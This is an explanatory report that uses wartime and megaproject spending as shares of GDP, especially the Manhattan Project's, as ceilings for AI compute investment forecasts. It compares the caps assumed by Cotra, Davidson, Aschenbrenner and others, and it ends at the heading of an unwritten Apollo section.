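# Wartime and megaproject spending as shares of GDP, as benchmarks for state investment in AI

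## How spending is measured as a share of GDP, and why AI forecasts need a ceiling

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips. The total amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is called the model's training compute. Models with more training compute have generally performed better, and developers can buy more compute if they have the money. A forecast of what AI will be able to do in ten years therefore usually includes a guess about how much somebody will spend on compute.

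Many forecasters take that guess from history. They look at how much of their output countries devoted to a single purpose, such as the Second World War, the Apollo moon landings, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The usual measure is spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year.

### Why spending has to level off

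Training compute at the frontier has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The dashboard also shows training costs growing 3.5x a year and, since 2023, chip performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x a year, which accounts for roughly all of the growth in compute, with spending contributing much more than hardware. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches almost the same split from older data by dividing 5x compute growth by 1.4x hardware growth, which leaves 3.57x a year for investment.

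Spending cannot grow 3.5x a year for long. A $1 billion training run in a $30 trillion economy would cost about 0.003% of GDP. At that growth rate, the cost would pass 1% of GDP in about four and a half years and exceed total GDP in a little over eight.

Forecasters recognized some time ago that AI spending could not keep growing exponentially. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared extrapolated training costs with a GDP growing 3% a year and found the trend unsustainable before the end of the decade. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels economics institute, expected AI investment on the same exponential path to reach macroeconomic size within five years and to become "totally unaffordable within a decade". World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolated training costs to nearly $6 trillion in 2035 and judged the figure implausible.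 The limit is also closer than some expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* assumed growth of about 1.6x a year from $380 million in 2025, which put a $233 billion training run around 2040. At 3.5x a year from the same starting point, costs would reach that level in about five years.

A long-range forecast needs a spending ceiling, meaning the highest share of GDP (or of gross world product, GWP, the sum of all countries' GDP) that it allows for AI compute or for one training run. Economic modelling has not produced a believable ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions GATE, an economic model in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today, and calls this prediction dubious. Forecasters can use historical precedent instead. A share of GDP works better than a dollar limit, which would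 be out of date within a few years, because the taxes and borrowing that pay for a state program grow with the economy.

Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as GDP. If GDP grows 3% a year in real terms and chips keep improving at 1.49x a year, training compute grows about 1.5x a year. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with about 17 months on the present trend.

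Raising the ceiling tenfold, say from 0.4% of GDP to 4%, postpones the slowdown by only about two years, because spending that grows 3.5x a year increases tenfold in about that time. But in every year after that, compute is ten times what it would have been under the lower ceiling, a gap that hardware progress alone would take more than five years to close. A forecast for 2040 therefore needs a carefully chosen ceiling, while a rough one is enough for 2028.

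Training compute can grow faster than hardware improves for a while after spending levels off. Developers can put a larger share of their chips into one run, which Epoch AI thinks could sustain 5x growth in training compute for one or two years after growth in a laboratory's total compute slows. They can also train for longer. Epoch AI found that run time grew about 1.53x a year, and that developers used their chips slightly more efficiently each year (about 1.1x, based on limited data). Longer runs supplied roughly a third of past growth in training compute, but Epoch AI thinks this contribution may end after 2027. Chips from earlier years also still work, so a flat annual budget keeps adding to the stock until retirements catch up with purchases. These gains are all temporary, since a developer can't put more than all of its chips into one run, and a run that lasts too long finishes on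 obsolete hardware with obsolete methods.

The size of a slowdown's effect on AI capabilities is disputed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. The paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, the model forecasts that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that agents able to complete them 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than they would without the slowdown.

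Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than research labor, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software quickly without more chips. If the assumption is wrong, a spending ceiling constrains capabilities much less. They tested the theory on two families of models and found that it fits well, with some flattening at the top, but they do not consider the test decisive.

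### From a share of GDP to a training run

A chain of multiplications connects the share to the compute:

Training compute = GDP × share spent × hardware fraction × price-performance × run time × utilization × run share

- GDP is the country's output for the year, in dollars.
- The share spent is the fraction of GDP that goes to AI compute in that year.
- The hardware fraction is the part of this budget that buys computing equipment, as opposed to buildings, power and staff.
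- Price-performance is the computing speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), that one dollar of hardware buys.
- Run time is the length of the training run in seconds.
- Utilization is the fraction of the hardware's rated speed that the run achieves in practice.
- Run share is the fraction of available compute that goes into the single largest training run.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume a project that spends $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of US GDP, with 80% going to hardware at 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The project pools all its hardware for one training run, which lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization. On these assumptions, a single year's purchases yield about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Berg and Ho then add up three years of purchases, with price-performance improving 1.3x a year, and double the speed on the assumption that the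 run uses a shorter number format. The total is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. These last two steps raise the estimate eightfold without changing the share of GDP, so two forecasts with the same spending ceiling can still differ widely.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) and 45% in nominal dollars, so a forecast built on nominal GDP should use the lower figure. These prices cover only the chip module, so the hardware fraction must count only chips. Otherwise the forecast treats servers and cabling as free. The speeds are peak figures from specification sheets, so the identity needs a separate term for utilization. Growth has also been uneven. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's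 Blackwell generation of chips, so a two-year forecast can fall entirely within a slow phase or a fast one.

### Four choices that change a historical share

The terms are multiplied together, so doubling the share doubles the estimated compute. Published shares for the same program can differ by more than a factor of two. For the Manhattan Project, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives 0.4% of GDP in the peak year, while the investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, gives 0.9%. Shares can differ this much even when the accounts are correct, because anyone computing a share must first make four decisions.

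The first is the period, because a program's peak-year spending, average annual spending and cumulative cost are different numbers. Cumulative cost is the most misleading, since dividing it by one year's GDP compares several years of spending with a single year of output. Average annual spending is a fair measure of what a country will sustain, so a forecast that holds AI spending at its ceiling for a decade should be checked against the average as well as the peak.

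Spending shares also depend on whether they count a whole agency or only its best-known program. In fiscal year 1966, NASA received $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI spending has the same ambiguity. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI-related data centers, computing hardware and networking at about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and all computing infrastructure at about 1.5%. No official series separates the two. Epoch AI estimates the AI part of computer spending by extending the 2015–2022 trend and attributing everything above it to AI.

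Spending can also be measured as budget authority, the legal permission a legislature gives an agency to commit money, or as outlays, the payments the agency makes. A large construction program may receive its authority in one year and pay its contractors over the next four, so authority tends to peak earlier and higher than outlays.

The last decision is which year's GDP to divide by. Dividing by GDP in the year the money was spent shows how large the effort was at the time. Today's GDP is far larger, so using it makes a past program look small, even after its cost is adjusted for inflation.

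A hypothetical program shows how much these decisions can change the result. Over five years, it spends $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion, while annual GDP stays at $1,000 billion. The legislature approves $6 billion of the $10 billion total in a single year. In the peak year, the agency running the program spends $7 billion on all its activities. Prices have since risen fivefold, and GDP has reached $20,000 billion.

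| What goes into the share | Calculation | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-year outlays, today's prices, today's GDP | $20bn / $20,000bn | 0.1% |
| Average-year outlays | $2bn / $1,000bn | 0.2% |
| Peak-year outlays, program alone | $4bn / $1,000bn | 0.4% |
| Peak-year budget authority | $6bn / $1,000bn | 0.6% |
| Peak-year outlays, whole agency | $7bn / $1,000bn | 0.7% |
| Cumulative cost over one year's GDP | $10bn / $1,000bn | 1.0% |

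The highest figure is ten times the lowest, though the arithmetic is correct in every row. The third row is the peak-year share, meaning the program's own outlays in its most expensive year divided by GDP in that year. It fits the compute identity best because that identity also divides one year's spending by the same year's GDP.

### Why not simply adjust for inflation?

Newspapers usually compare programs in constant dollars, which is a poor measure of effort because the economies that paid for the older programs were much smaller. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS*, for example, reports that global AI investment has passed the combined inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the International Space Station, which may well be right. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. Berg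 and Ho calculate that its peak-year share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion in a single year in the present US economy.

MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* makes the more general point that the right measure depends on the kind of expenditure. A consumer price index suits a loaf of bread, while wages or GDP per person show how affordable the loaf was. Williamson and Cain's *Defining Measures of Worth* is subtitled "Most are better than the CPI". MeasuringWorth's *Explaining the Measures of Worth* describes a share of GDP as opportunity cost in terms of total output, or "the importance of the item to society as a whole", which is close to what a forecaster wants to know about a national project.

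An AI budget in constant dollars depends heavily on the price index used to adjust for inflation. Statisticians treat a faster chip at the same price as a fall in price, so Epoch AI notes that real spending on computers grows faster than nominal spending, while real spending on data-center construction grows more slowly because building costs are rising. Dividing nominal spending by nominal GDP avoids this dependence on a price index.

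Equal shares of GDP may not be equal sacrifices, because a rich country that gives up 1% of its output has more left per person than a poor one that does the same. If so, the shares of the 1940s somewhat understate what a government could ask for now. This effect is hard to quantify, and political willingness to pay may have fallen since then.

### What a share of GDP leaves out

Spending as a share of GDP measures what a government paid, which can differ greatly from what the country gave up. One reason is idle capacity. When factories stand empty and many people are out of work, a new program can employ them without taking much from anyone else, and GDP rises along with the spending. In a fully employed economy, the same share has to come out of consumption or other investment. A precedent that began in a slump is therefore weaker evidence of what a fully employed economy would tolerate.

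Conscription, by contrast, makes the budget understate the labor a war absorbed, because an army pays draftees less than it would have to offer volunteers. Priority access to materials has a similar effect. Berg and Ho mention that the Manhattan Project held a AAA rating, which put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. The US government can still demand priority under the Defense Production Act. This power is very valuable when materials are scarce, but its value is not recorded in the program's accounts. A state AI program without it would have to bid for chips at market prices, so the same share of GDP would buy fewer of them.

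AI spending as a share of GDP can overstate the share of domestic output that goes to AI, because the spending includes imported chips but GDP counts only domestic production. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, while net imports of computers, peripherals and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

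The last distinction is between purchases and transfers. When a government buys a ship or hires an engineer, it uses some of the country's output. When it pays a pension or an unemployment benefit, it only moves income, and the recipient decides what to buy. GDP includes purchases but not transfers, so a government whose budget equals 40% of GDP may use far less than 40% of the country's output. Project appraisers routinely separate the two, and a World Bank handbook lists transfer payments under a separate heading. Popular lists of precedents often combine them. Tunguz lists the New Deal, at 7.7% of GDP, alongside Apollo and the Manhattan Project, though New Deal budgets included relief payments as well as dams and roads.

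Only purchases of compute belong in the identity's share term. A tax credit for data centers or a subsidy to a chipmaker is a transfer to a company, and some of it rewards investment the company would have made anyway. Subsidies worth 1% of GDP might therefore add much less than 1% of GDP in chips, or they might add more if they attract private investment.

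## The ceilings that published AI forecasts assume

Forecasters have put the limit on AI spending anywhere from 0.4% of one country's GDP to 10% of the world's. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how much people will pay. The rest arises because some forecasts cap the cost of a single training run and others cap a year's spending on computing.

The best-known ceiling is on the cost of a single training run. It comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), which forecasters usually call Bio Anchors. The report estimates when we will have transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. It uses the human brain and other biological reference points to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then works out when somebody could afford that much. Cotra explained in an interview with Filan that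 her model uses the year in which one transformative training run becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year in which transformative AI arrives. The model therefore needs a limit on how much one run can cost.

She limited spending on the final training run to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project and Apollo. By her estimates, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or about 0.3% a year, and Apollo cost 3.6% over its four peak years, or about 0.9% a year. She reasoned that a government could sustain about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years, and raised this to 1% a year for five years because transformative AI would be worth more than either program. The whole project could then spend 5% of one year's GDP. She assumed that it would cost five times as much as the final training run, with most of the money going to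 salaries, data and smaller experiments, which leaves 1% of GDP for the run.

The ceiling on spending for a final training run depends as much on the project's overhead as on historical precedents. Cotra thought a project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, so a budget of 5% of GDP would leave between 0.5% and 2.5% of GDP for the run.

Cotra based her cap on past government spending and the path up to it on company finances. The most expensive training run in 2020 had probably cost between $2 million and $8 million. She expected the cost to reach $1 billion by 2025, doubling every six months, and about $100 billion by 2040, doubling roughly every two years. Hadshar quotes her reasons in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Cotra thought a large technology company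 might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, or 10% to 50% of its market value. On this path, a run would reach the cap of 1% of US GDP in the early 2040s, after which spending would grow with the economy at 3% a year.

A reader asked Cotra why she had tied the cap to one country's GDP instead of gross world product (GWP). She replied that she had considered GWP, but would then have wanted a lower percentage because the world coordinates less well than a single nation. GDP also gave her more reference points, though she was unsure about the choice. The choice matters more for a company, which can raise capital in many countries, than for a government, which mostly taxes its own residents.

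### A cap on all computing

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) built on Bio Anchors to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Davidson capped the world's annual spending on computing at 10% of GWP, or roughly $10 trillion. He started from wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI came to do the work that human brains do now, he argued, the world might pay a similar share of its income to rent the chips. He lowered that share to 10% because AI systems have other running costs and the world might pay less for AI labor than it pays people, for instance if physical inputs limited production.

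The size of that cut is a judgment, and the text has two values for it. Right after stating 10%, Davidson asks "Why 30%?", and a footnote uses 30% to calculate the limit for a single training run. The 30% looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. Davidson thought the largest run could use at most about a tenth of the world's annual computing, for example 30% of all chips for four months. A tenth of 30% gives the footnote's limit of 3% of GWP for one run. With the 10% cap, the limit is 1%.

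The same footnote restates the Bio Anchors cap as 0.25% of GWP, because the US produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson's limit for one run is therefore four times Cotra's if the world spends 10% of GWP on computing, and twelve times if it spends 30%. He defended the higher figure by arguing that AI systems would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year before anyone trained artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks. Even a twelvefold gap is small compared with the other uncertainties in these models. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the compute needed for a transformative model span about 22 orders of magnitude.

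In Davidson's model, AGI usually arrived before spending reached the cap. He also expected chip production to limit spending growth to about 22% a year. At that rate, the semiconductor industry's entire revenue, then $550 billion, would take about 13 years to reach $10 trillion.

The wage argument is a poor guide to what a government would pay in advance, because it describes an economy in which AI already does much of the work. It also equates rent with investment, but the rent on a chip includes its owner's profit, so a world that paid 10% of its income in chip rents might spend well under 10% on new chips.

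### Precedent and expected return

Cotra based the ceiling mainly on what governments have paid for other projects, while Davidson based it on the income that AI could produce. A ceiling based on expected income rises as the forecaster becomes more optimistic about AI, but one based on past spending stays roughly the same.

Forecasters who use precedent mostly choose two American programs, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) considered what a government might do once the remaining steps to AGI were clear enough for a large engineering project. They chose the two programs for their strategic urgency and put peak spending on each at about 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when they wrote. Less urgent scientific projects have had much smaller budgets. The Large Hadron Collider averaged about $475 million a year during construction,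 and the ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion.

Levin and Maas also argued that money helps only when researchers know what to spend it on. They wrote that if the US had put 40% of its GDP into military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. A government that understands this may spend far less than any ceiling allows until it sees a technical plan it believes.

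Berg and Ho based their lower budget, 0.4% of US GDP, on the Manhattan Project and their higher one, 0.8%, on NASA's total budget at the peak of Apollo. They included spending on this scale in their definition of an AI Manhattan Project and assumed that it would have political support, so they were not predicting that the spending would happen. They also found that the higher budget was about what US buyers would spend on Nvidia hardware anyway if Nvidia's revenue continued on its trend.

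Past projects are an imperfect guide to a spending ceiling, because a country may have been willing to pay more than the project's budget. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both reached their goals. Their budgets are good evidence that a government will pay 0.4% to 0.9% of GDP for something it considers urgent, but weak evidence that it would refuse to pay 2%.

In her exchange about GWP, Cotra described an alternative based on returns. A forecaster could estimate how much the world would gain from a transformative model and how much of that gain its developer would keep, then calculate what a rational firm should invest. She expected firms to invest less than this, because they can't raise unlimited capital. Without that constraint, the expected returns can justify almost any sum. Davidson calculated, for example, that automating a fifth of cognitive tasks would raise world output by about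 25%, or $20 trillion a year, because workers could concentrate on the other four-fifths. The GATE model's $25 trillion comes from similar reasoning. The method is also partly circular, since the forecaster has to know what AI will be able to do before estimating the spending needed to achieve it.

Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, set no ceiling on its forecast and defended it with both expected revenue and historical precedent. He extended recent trends to project world AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. By about 2030, the largest single cluster of chips would cost more than $1 trillion and need over a fifth of current US electricity production. He argued that AI would pay for the cluster if it automated even a fraction of white-collar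 jobs, because white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. For precedent, he compared spending of $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, with private investment in British railways, which totaled about 40% of British GDP over the decade from 1841 to 1850.

His precedents support the $1 trillion figure better than the $8 trillion one. The railways cost about 4% of GDP a year on average, whereas $8 trillion is about a quarter of present US GDP. Only his wartime and Chinese examples reach that share, and the Chinese figure, more than 40% of GDP, covers all investment in the country. As a world total, $8 trillion is not far below Davidson's cap.

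A training run on a trillion-dollar cluster would also cost much less than $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster behind GPT-4 cost $500 million, while the common estimate of $100 million for training the model covers only a few months' rent of the chips. At the same ratio, a run on a $1 trillion cluster would cost about $200 billion, or 0.7% of US GDP, which is under Cotra's cap.

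### The forecasts compared with spending by 2026

Cotra's forecast that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 was close, though probably a little early. Epoch AI's figure for that year was $380 million, which less than a year of further growth would bring to $1 billion.

Other forecasters did worse despite having more recent information. In 2022, FRI ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Some participants thought costs had stalled at around $10 million, or that the technology industry was running out of easy money. Hadshar noted that estimates available by 2023 already showed the tournament's figures to be wrong.

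Cotra was much further off about the years after 2025. She expected spending on the largest run to double every two years, far slower than 3.5x a year. If the faster growth continued, the largest run would cost $100 billion around 2030 instead of 2040, and would reach 1% of US GDP about a year after that. Her cap would then start to limit spending over a decade earlier than she planned for. A later assessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, praises the report for anticipating the AI boom but calls its AGI date, around the 2050s, no longer plausible.

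The precedent-based budgets look smaller now than when they were proposed. In 2020, no AI laboratory had secured even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and Levin and Maas thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be effectively beyond the private sector. Juniewicz estimates that by early 2026 companies were spending about 0.8% of US GDP on AI infrastructure, or about $250 billion a year. That equals the higher of Berg and Ho's two scenarios, although several competing firms share the spending and no single project controls the chips.

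Aschenbrenner forecast world spending of $500 billion for 2026, and early in the year the US alone was spending at half that rate. His forecast is therefore at least the right order of magnitude so far. His figures for 2028 and 2030 will be harder to reach, since each is four times the one before.

The table separates yearly spending from the cost of a single training run. Where a forecast gives only a share of US GDP, the dollar figure is calculated from 2025 GDP.

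| Forecast | What the figure covers | Level | In dollars | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | One training run | 1% of the largest country's GDP | About $305 billion | Manhattan Project and Apollo, raised because AI is worth more |
| Levin and Maas (2020) | One state project, per year | 0.4% of US GDP | $80 billion in 2020 | Peak years of the Manhattan Project and Apollo |
| Davidson (2023) | All computing worldwide, per year | 10% of GWP | About $10 trillion | Share of income now paid as wages, reduced |
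| Davidson (2023), implied | One training run | 1% of GWP (3% in his footnote) | About $1 trillion | One run can use a tenth of a year's computing |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | All AI investment worldwide in 2030 | No cap | $8 trillion | Trend, defended by returns and precedents |
| Berg and Ho (2025) | One state project, per year | 0.4% to 0.8% of US GDP | $122 billion to $244 billion | Peak years of the Manhattan Project and NASA |

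## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, and about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. It began after scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it through a new unit, the Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves.

### Where the money went

Most of the money paid for factories. A bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody could make more than traces of either. The Army built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site up to the end of 1945, using figures from Hewlett and Anderson's history of the Atomic Energy Commission. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) adds that book's division of spending into plant and operations.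 The book does not define the two terms, but Wellerstein thinks "plant" probably means construction and other one-off costs.

| Site or purpose | Plant ($m) | Operations ($m) | Total ($m) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 883 | 306 | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 340 | 50 | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 21 | 83 | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 37 | 37 | 74 | 4% |
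| Research and development | 63 | 6 | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 23 | 15 | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 16 | 11 | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,382 | 508 | 1,890 | 100% |

Two enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, K-25 and Y-12, accounted for more than half of the Manhattan Project's cost, while Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4%.

K-25 and Y-12 both enriched uranium, but by different methods. According to a report that Roosevelt approved in June 1942, any of four methods might produce the explosive material, and the Army pursued several at once because it couldn't tell which would work. It also built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but hardly used the plants' output. The project's cost therefore includes a good deal of spending on alternatives and backups, and a government that had known the right method in advance could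 probably have built the bomb for less.

### Spending by year

Annual costs for each facility are apparently unknown, according to Brookings, but running totals give a rough profile of spending on the whole project. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion so far (Patterson 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The total reached $1.89 billion by the end of that year and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure*. These totals imply spending of about $0.7 billion over the rest of 1945 and $0.3 billion in 1946.

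Brookings gives 1944 as the year of highest spending, so the project must have spent more than about $0.7 billion that year, but no more than the $1.2 billion Patterson reported for the whole project up to February 1945. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* puts US GDP in 1944 at $224.4 billion, so the peak-year share was between 0.3% and 0.5%.

Monthly spending fits this range. The project was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program. A full year at that rate would be $1.2 billion, or 0.53% of GDP. But mid-1944 was the peak, so the average month must have cost less. An average of $75 million would give $0.9 billion for the year, or 0.4% of GDP, the share the Congressional Research Service reports.

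The table shows the resulting estimates. They are approximate, since Patterson gave a round number and his accounts may have been out of date.

| Year | Estimated spending | US GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 and 1943 together | $0.3bn | $369bn | 0.1% |
| 1944 | $0.9bn | $224bn | 0.4% |
| 1945 | $0.7bn | $228bn | 0.3% |
| 1946 | $0.3bn | $228bn | 0.1% |

A note in the Congressional Research Service report gives 1946 as the peak year, which is almost certainly a mistake. Construction peaked in early 1944, according to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, and the war ended in August 1945. Spending in calendar year 1946 was only about 0.13% of GDP. In fiscal year 1946, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946 and included the last weeks of the war, the project spent about $0.55 billion, or 0.24% of GDP, if spending was fairly even within each year.

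The report's own percentages also indicate that the 0.4% figure belongs to an earlier year, 1944. The report puts peak spending at 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, so federal outlays must have been about 40% of GDP. They were near that level at the height of the war but far below it after the armed forces demobilized.

Spending on the project averaged about 0.2% of GDP over its five years. Cotra used a higher average, 0.3%, because she put the cumulative cost at 1.7% of one year's GDP. For a cost of $2.19 billion, that implies a GDP of about $129 billion, but GDP was already $166 billion in 1942. Dividing the cost by one year's GDP from the project period gives 1.0% to 1.3%.

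### Why other tables give 0.9%

Tunguz lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP, more than double the share derived above. His table gives $36 billion in 2025 dollars as the project's peak spending in a single year, 1945. But the same table converts $63 billion of war spending in 1944 into $1,152 billion today, a factor of about 18. Dividing $36 billion by 18 gives $2 billion, which is roughly what the whole project cost.

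The calculation behind the 0.9% is therefore:

$2 billion (all years) / $228 billion (GDP in 1945) = 0.88%

The mistake is easy to make because both histories Tunguz cites for the project, the Brookings page and Wellerstein's post, give cumulative costs. The peak-year share would be 0.9% only if the project had spent nearly all its money in one year. In an economy of $30.5 trillion, the difference between 0.4% and 0.9% is about $150 billion a year.

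### How the government paid for it

The original estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service. The final cost was about fifteen times higher. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the estimate or the increase.

At first, the War Department paid for the project from money that Congress had given the Corps of Engineers for other work. By 1944 this was no longer enough, and officials worried that Germany was ahead. They asked congressional leaders for $800 million, equal to 0.36% of that year's GDP, and arranged to hide it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight legislators knew. She found no sign that anyone questioned the item when the bill reached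 the floor.

Accounts differ on how much those few legislators understood. The Congressional Research Service, citing Groves and other experts, describes the arrangement as a "blank check" from leaders who "remained completely in the dark". But in a memoir that Edmondson read, Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended one of the secret meetings, wrote that he was astonished to learn about a bomb of such power. The leaders probably knew what the money was for, but could not judge whether $800 million was a reasonable price.

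The government could hide so much money because total US war spending was more than a hundred times the cost of the project. According to Brookings, the Army spent about three times as much on tanks as the project cost. Wellerstein estimates that the B-29 bombers built during the war cost about $2.5 billion, also more than the project.

The workforce was harder to hide than the money. Patterson wrote in his memorandum that the project employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. He described "a growing restlessness and impatience" over the project's size and cost and the lack of official information. The War Department refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit Hanford. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough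 breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while.

Congress still provided money when the War Department asked for it. When "expediting production" funds ran short in February 1945, Patterson asked the House subcommittee for permission to transfer money from other War Department accounts. He refused to answer several questions, and the members raised no objection. Engel and a few colleagues were eventually allowed to visit Oak Ridge. Groves wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns that Groves's stories should be treated with some skepticism.

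Congress as a whole therefore never considered whether a new weapon was worth 0.4% of GDP. The project shows what a president and a few legislators could commit in wartime, but it is poor evidence of what a legislature would approve after an open debate. Hiding the same share would also be harder now, because federal spending is a smaller part of GDP than in 1944 and 0.4% of GDP would take up more of the budget.

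### What the dollar cost leaves out

Money alone could not buy scarce materials during the war, because factories had more orders than they could fill. The War Production Board, which controlled industry, made them fill orders by priority rating. The project's basic rating was AA-3 in July 1942, and rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. Officials kept the rating level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention, according to an internal history by the Manhattan District (1947).

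From September 1942, the District could also give an order a AAA rating when a lower rating would not get it delivered in time. The AAA rating that Berg and Ho mention therefore applied to particular orders, not to everything the project bought. The District also ranked high in urgency for machine tools, and from June 1943 it could buy them without the Board's prior approval. The Board allotted it steel, copper and aluminum, and issued hundreds of special directives to keep its orders on schedule or move them forward.

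The project had first claim on workers too. In May 1944, Patterson and the deputy chairman of the War Manpower Commission signed a letter placing its priority "above that of any other activity", but the War Department was still having trouble recruiting enough workers in February 1945.

None of these privileges appears in the project's accounts, and nobody has put a value on them. If the project had paid 50% more for everything it bought in 1944, its spending that year would have been 0.6% of GDP instead of 0.4%. The Manhattan District claims that the project could not have succeeded without its priority, in which case no amount of extra spending could have replaced it.

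Physical measures also suggest that the project's burden was larger than its share of GDP. Wellerstein cites Cameron Reed's research showing that the project used about 0.9% of the country's electricity, well below the one-seventh that some popular histories claim for Oak Ridge alone. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* repeats an estimate that the project took over half of the Army's construction labor and steel in 1943, when its spending was still under 0.2% of GDP. That estimate comes from a popular account and may be too high, but large construction projects do strain some industries much more than the economy as a whole.

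### What the project needed and what the state would have paid

There is little sign that the Manhattan Project ever reached the limit of what the government would pay. Its cost rose to fifteen times the first estimate, and neither Congress nor the president cut the project back. Spending fell in 1945, before the war ended, because the largest plants were already built.

More money would not necessarily have produced a bomb sooner. According to *The Manhattan Project*, in the summer of 1944 Y-12 was having trouble starting up, K-25 still lacked a suitable barrier for separating the uranium, and Hanford was short of uranium slugs for its reactors. Engineers had to solve these problems before more spending on the plants could help much.

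The government would have had good reason to pay more if the project had needed it. The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, cites a Pentagon estimate that the war cost the United States $288 billion. At the average daily rate, the Manhattan Project cost about as much as ten days of war. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, the project would have been worth its cost in money alone if a working bomb shortened the war by three and a half months. Officials also feared that Germany would get the bomb first, which would have justified spending even more.

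The 0.4% share is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what the United States would have paid for the bomb in wartime. The upper bound is unknown, and may have depended on secrecy as much as on money. Patterson was already struggling to keep Congress quiet about a project that took 1% of federal spending. If the project had been several times larger, the War Department would probably have had to explain it to many more legislators, who might have refused to fund an unproven weapon.

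## Apollo and federal research spending since 1940

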